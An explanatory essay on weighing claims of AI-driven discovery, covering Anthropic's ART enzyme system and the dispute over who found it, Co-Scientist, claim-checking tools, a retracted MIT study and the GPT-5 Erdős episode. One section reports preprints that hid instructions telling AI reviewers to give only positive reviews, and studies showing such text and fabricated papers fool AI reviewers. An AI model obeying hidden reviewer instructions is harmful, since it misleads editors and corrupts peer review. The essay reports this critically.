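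"Autonomous" usually describes one stage of a project. People may still have chosen the question, built the tools, decided which results to pursue and done the laboratory work. In a full cycle, an AI would propose a hypothesis, learn from an experiment and revise the hypothesis, and Zitnik considers the evidence for this "still often anecdotal". Claude designed protein binders with almost no human help, but Anthropic writes in *Claude accelerates protein design* that it would expect stronger results if expert designers guided the model. The share of designs that bound their target ranged from 90% for one target to 0% for another. "Autonomous" describes how the work was done, so even when the word is accurate, it doesn't show that the results were reliable.

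A claim that a model "outperforms experts" depends on which experts took part and what they had to work with. Suppose five radiologists score 78%, 80%, 82%, 84% and 86% on a set of images, and a model scores 83%. The model beats their average of 82% but loses to two of them, and it might lose to a majority vote of all five. The test also may not measure the experts' real skill. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays without receiving any X-rays, so a high score on those questions doesn't show that a model can read X-rays.

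Claims that AI did "years of work in days" often compare the time it took to produce an idea with the time it took to complete a whole research project. One example is the headline *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years*, about Google's Co-Scientist and José Penadés's work on antibiotic resistance. His team had asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces can build the protein shell of a virus but not the tail that a virus uses to enter a cell. The answer, which the program ranked first, was that the DNA takes tails from many different viruses. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* adds that some of the program's other hypotheses opened new lines of research in the researchers' laboratories.

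The program produced the hypothesis in two days, but the scientists had spent much of their time on experiments to show that it was true. Suppose scientists spend the first six months of a five-year project finding an idea and the rest testing it. A program that supplies the idea in two days would shorten the project by about 10%.

The program also had a head start. In March 2025, New Scientist reported that the material given to Co-Scientist included a 2023 paper by the same team about how such DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés said that all the pieces had been published, but in different places. Some readers discussing the headline online wondered whether the wording of the question had given away part of the answer, a "clever Hans" effect named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. It is fair to say that, given a well-posed question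 and the team's earlier work, the program ranked the correct explanation first within two days. This is a useful result, but it is far from showing that the program can replace years of research.

### The enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced its biology laboratory and the laboratory's first result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that Claude "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system", with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The system lies in the DNA of phages, viruses that infect bacteria.

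CRISPR is a defence that many bacteria use against such viruses. It includes an array, a stretch of DNA in which the same short sequence repeats at regular intervals, with pieces of viral DNA stored between the repeats. The bacterium copies the array into short RNA molecules, which guide a cutting protein to matching DNA. Scientists turned this mechanism into a tool for editing genes. Comparing the new system to CRISPR therefore raises large expectations, and it matters which features the two share.

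The company published a technical report with the announcement. It then posted a preprint (a paper that has not been through peer review) on 11 October, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the clearest account of the search. The scientists asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went.

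The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, which Anthropic rounds to 950 agents. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and wrote 19 reports for people to read. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) gives rounder figures of 3,500 candidates and 20 selected for further study. One agent, reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats and looked for similar ones in known systems and published papers.

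Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a repeat. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array is copied into a set of distinct short RNAs. In existing data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up to 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A phage is unlikely to make this much RNA by accident, so the array probably has a function.

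Nobody knows what that function is. Constantin reports that the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or acts on these RNAs. None of the arrays has the *cas* genes, the genes for the proteins that CRISPR systems use. So the arrays resemble CRISPR in their DNA layout and their short RNAs.

Anthropic's best argument that ART could matter is that only a handful of known systems share its features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to study it, but a handful is a small sample, and biologists may know those systems because they do something striking. The announcement also lists three odd findings that changed biology: CRISPR itself, the enzymes that cut DNA at specific sequences, and a heat-resistant enzyme from a Yellowstone hot spring. It leaves out how many odd findings led nowhere. Even CRISPR took 25 years to become an editing tool. Biologists first reported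 the repeats in 1987, showed in 2007 that they protect bacteria, and turned the system into an editing tool in 2012.

### Who found it first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). He first came across the enzymes in 2022 in "jumbo" phages, which have unusually large genomes, and his team called the enzymes "jumbotrons". He said that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published any of this.

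Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the team had also used Anthropic's models regularly for three years. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, according to Recul, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. He later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". But he said he could not show that Anthropic had used his work and was not accusing the company of taking it deliberately. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he has stopped using Claude.

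Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It had already acknowledged in the announcement that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a somewhat similar system.

The match between the two findings is weak evidence that Claude learned from Mestre. If Claude had learned about the pattern from Mestre's conversations, an agent would probably have reported it. But an agent that had never encountered his work could also have found the evenly spaced repeats once it looked at the DNA beside the enzyme, as Mestre's team did. Both explanations predict the match, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If Mestre's team saw the same array independently, though, the array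 is more likely to be real.

Better evidence is possible on both questions. Mestre could show an independent reviewer dated files that describe the array and the partner gene. An outside auditor could check which data Anthropic used for training. Researchers could also give the same stretch of DNA to another company's model that was trained before September 2026 and has no web access. If that model also found the array, nobody would need Mestre's conversations to explain how Claude found it.

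### What other biologists thought of it

In Anthropic's own announcement, Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who had read the preprint, called the work "genuinely intriguing". He added only that the finding merited further investigation, which is consistent with the evidence.

Other biologists were less impressed. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the hard part is working out what they do. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

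Recul also reports comments made to CNN. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such AI systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them, and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary because they show neither gene editing nor a mechanism. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had nevertheless changed, because an agent had started from a broad instruction and judged for itself what was interesting in the data.

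These opinions conflict less than they seem to, because Sudre is describing how the agents searched, while Engelhart is describing what the result shows about biology. Shipman's remark needs the same scrutiny as Anthropic's claim, because "these systems" could mean just the enzymes, which were already in the literature, or the enzymes together with the array and the partner gene. The remark would count against the claim of novelty only if it meant the latter.

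The announcement's word "autonomously" is partly right. According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". People also chose reverse transcriptases as the target, read the 19 reports and did all the laboratory work. Amodei's wording, "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", is more accurate.

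| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agents searched for 21.5 hours without human input | Holds, on the company's account | The technical report gives detailed counts, but they are Anthropic's own |
| A repeat array and a partner gene lie beside the enzyme | Holds | Others can inspect the DNA, and Mestre describes the same signatures |
| The array produces short RNAs | Holds | Laboratory tests and existing phage data agree |
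| The system is new to science | Open | The enzyme was known. No published description of the whole system has come to light, but Mestre says his team had one in draft |
| Claude learned about it from Mestre's conversations | Open, with no direct evidence | The match has another good explanation, and Anthropic denies training on such data |
| Claude discovered it autonomously | Goes beyond the evidence | True of the search, but not of the later analysis or the experiments |
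| It resembles CRISPR | Holds for the layout and the short RNAs only | It has no *cas* genes and no known function |
| It could change gene editing | Goes beyond the evidence | Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active |

The last statement came mainly from the press, not the technical report. The full headline of Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* adds that the system "could rewrite the future of gene editing". Amodei had encouraged such hopes by raising the possibility of a new way to edit genes, though he also wrote that any use in biotechnology was still unclear. Bassi (2026), *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, in Smithsonian Magazine, handled this better because the summary below its headline states that the system's function is unknown and that it may have no use. However, the summary also calls the work a major advance because the AI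 did it "mostly on its own".

A version the evidence supports might read: "In a 21.5-hour search without human input, AI agents found a repeating pattern and a partner gene beside a known type of viral enzyme. Laboratory tests show that the virus copies the pattern into short RNAs. Nobody knows what the system does, and another team says it had already seen the pattern but not published it."

This is still a respectable result. The agents reduced about 200,000 clusters to 19 reports in less than a day, and at least one report was worth a laboratory's time. A reader would also need to know what happened to the other 18 to judge how well the agents choose.

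### Can a program do the checking?

Comparing every claim with its evidence is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. *RIGOURATE* (January 2026) describes a system that takes a claim from a machine-learning paper, finds the relevant evidence in the rest of the paper and scores the claim for overstatement. Its developers built the system from more than 10,000 claims in papers from two leading conferences, and report that it outperformed strong baselines.

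The system's accuracy is mainly its agreement with scores that eight language models originally supplied, and that the developers then calibrated with comments from peer reviewers and checked with human raters. The system also looks for evidence only inside the paper, so it can't detect leakage that the researchers didn't notice or an earlier discovery that they didn't cite.

How often a checker's warnings are right also depends on how common overstated claims are. Suppose 20 of every 100 claims are overstated, and a checker catches 80% of those but also flags 20% of the sound ones. It will flag 16 overstated claims and 16 sound ones, so half of its warnings will be wrong. That is accurate enough to help an editor decide what to read closely, but not to accuse anyone of overstating their results.

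Language models that review whole papers have a more serious weakness, because authors can manipulate them. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints, from 14 institutions in eight countries, with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The instructions asked for a positive review only, and some were in white text on a white background. In *Are We There Yet?*, Rui Ye and colleagues (2024) showed that such hidden text raises the scores models give. They estimated that manipulating 5% of reviews could push 12% of papers out of the top 30%.

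Editors can easily remove hidden text once they know to look for it, but it is harder to keep good presentation from misleading reviewers. In *BadScientist* (2025), Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had a program write papers with invented results and no real experiments, then gave them to AI reviewers. Many of the papers scored high enough for acceptance. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still recommended accepting it.

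All three findings concern models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Models can also be excellent at finding specific errors. Some of GPT-6 Astra's "wrong" answers in theoretical physics, for example, exposed mistakes in the human solutions. A person can easily confirm such an error by checking the disputed step, but an overall score gives the reader nothing to check. Asking a model for a list of possible faults therefore makes more sense than asking for a verdict.

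### The materials study that MIT disowned

People tend to check a claim less carefully when it fits what they already expect. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported the effects of an AI tool that a large American company gave to 1,018 scientists looking for new materials. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The best scientists gained the most, and 82% of the scientists found their work less satisfying.

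Both optimists and pessimists could cite the study, which reported extra discoveries but also inequality and unhappy scientists. Two prominent MIT economists praised it, and *The Wall Street Journal* and *Nature* covered it before any journal had published it.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked the two economists how the technology worked and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have made such gains. They took the questions to MIT, which conducted a confidential review. In May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint site. It gave no details, citing privacy law and its own policy.

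Readers who traced the news stories to the paper would not have found the problem, because the paper was long and detailed. Asking who had tested the claim would have helped more. The study had one author and did not name the company, and nobody else had access to the data. Many honest studies of companies have the same limits, so these facts did not prove wrongdoing, but they were a reason to call the result unconfirmed until the company or a second team supported it.

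The withdrawal removes one piece of evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help them. The question is as open as it was before November 2024.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on 11 others. The claim relied on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, which listed the problems as "open", meaning only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

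Asking Bloom what "open" meant would have prevented the mistake. The corrected claim was still worth making, because the papers were hard to find and some did not mention Erdős's problem by name. A tool that finds forgotten solutions can save a mathematician months of duplicate work.

Many people also overclaimed in the other direction, taking the episode as proof that language models could only retrieve what people had already written. Within seven months, in May 2026, an AI refuted an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture, and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came that November. Readers were right to discount Weil's post, but it was not a good reason to discount the whole field.

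Critics' statements need the same scrutiny as announcements. "AI can't do original mathematics" omits the date, the system and the number of problems attempted. The evidence of October 2025 supported a narrower claim that is still true, that the ten solutions Weil credited to GPT-5 were already in the literature.
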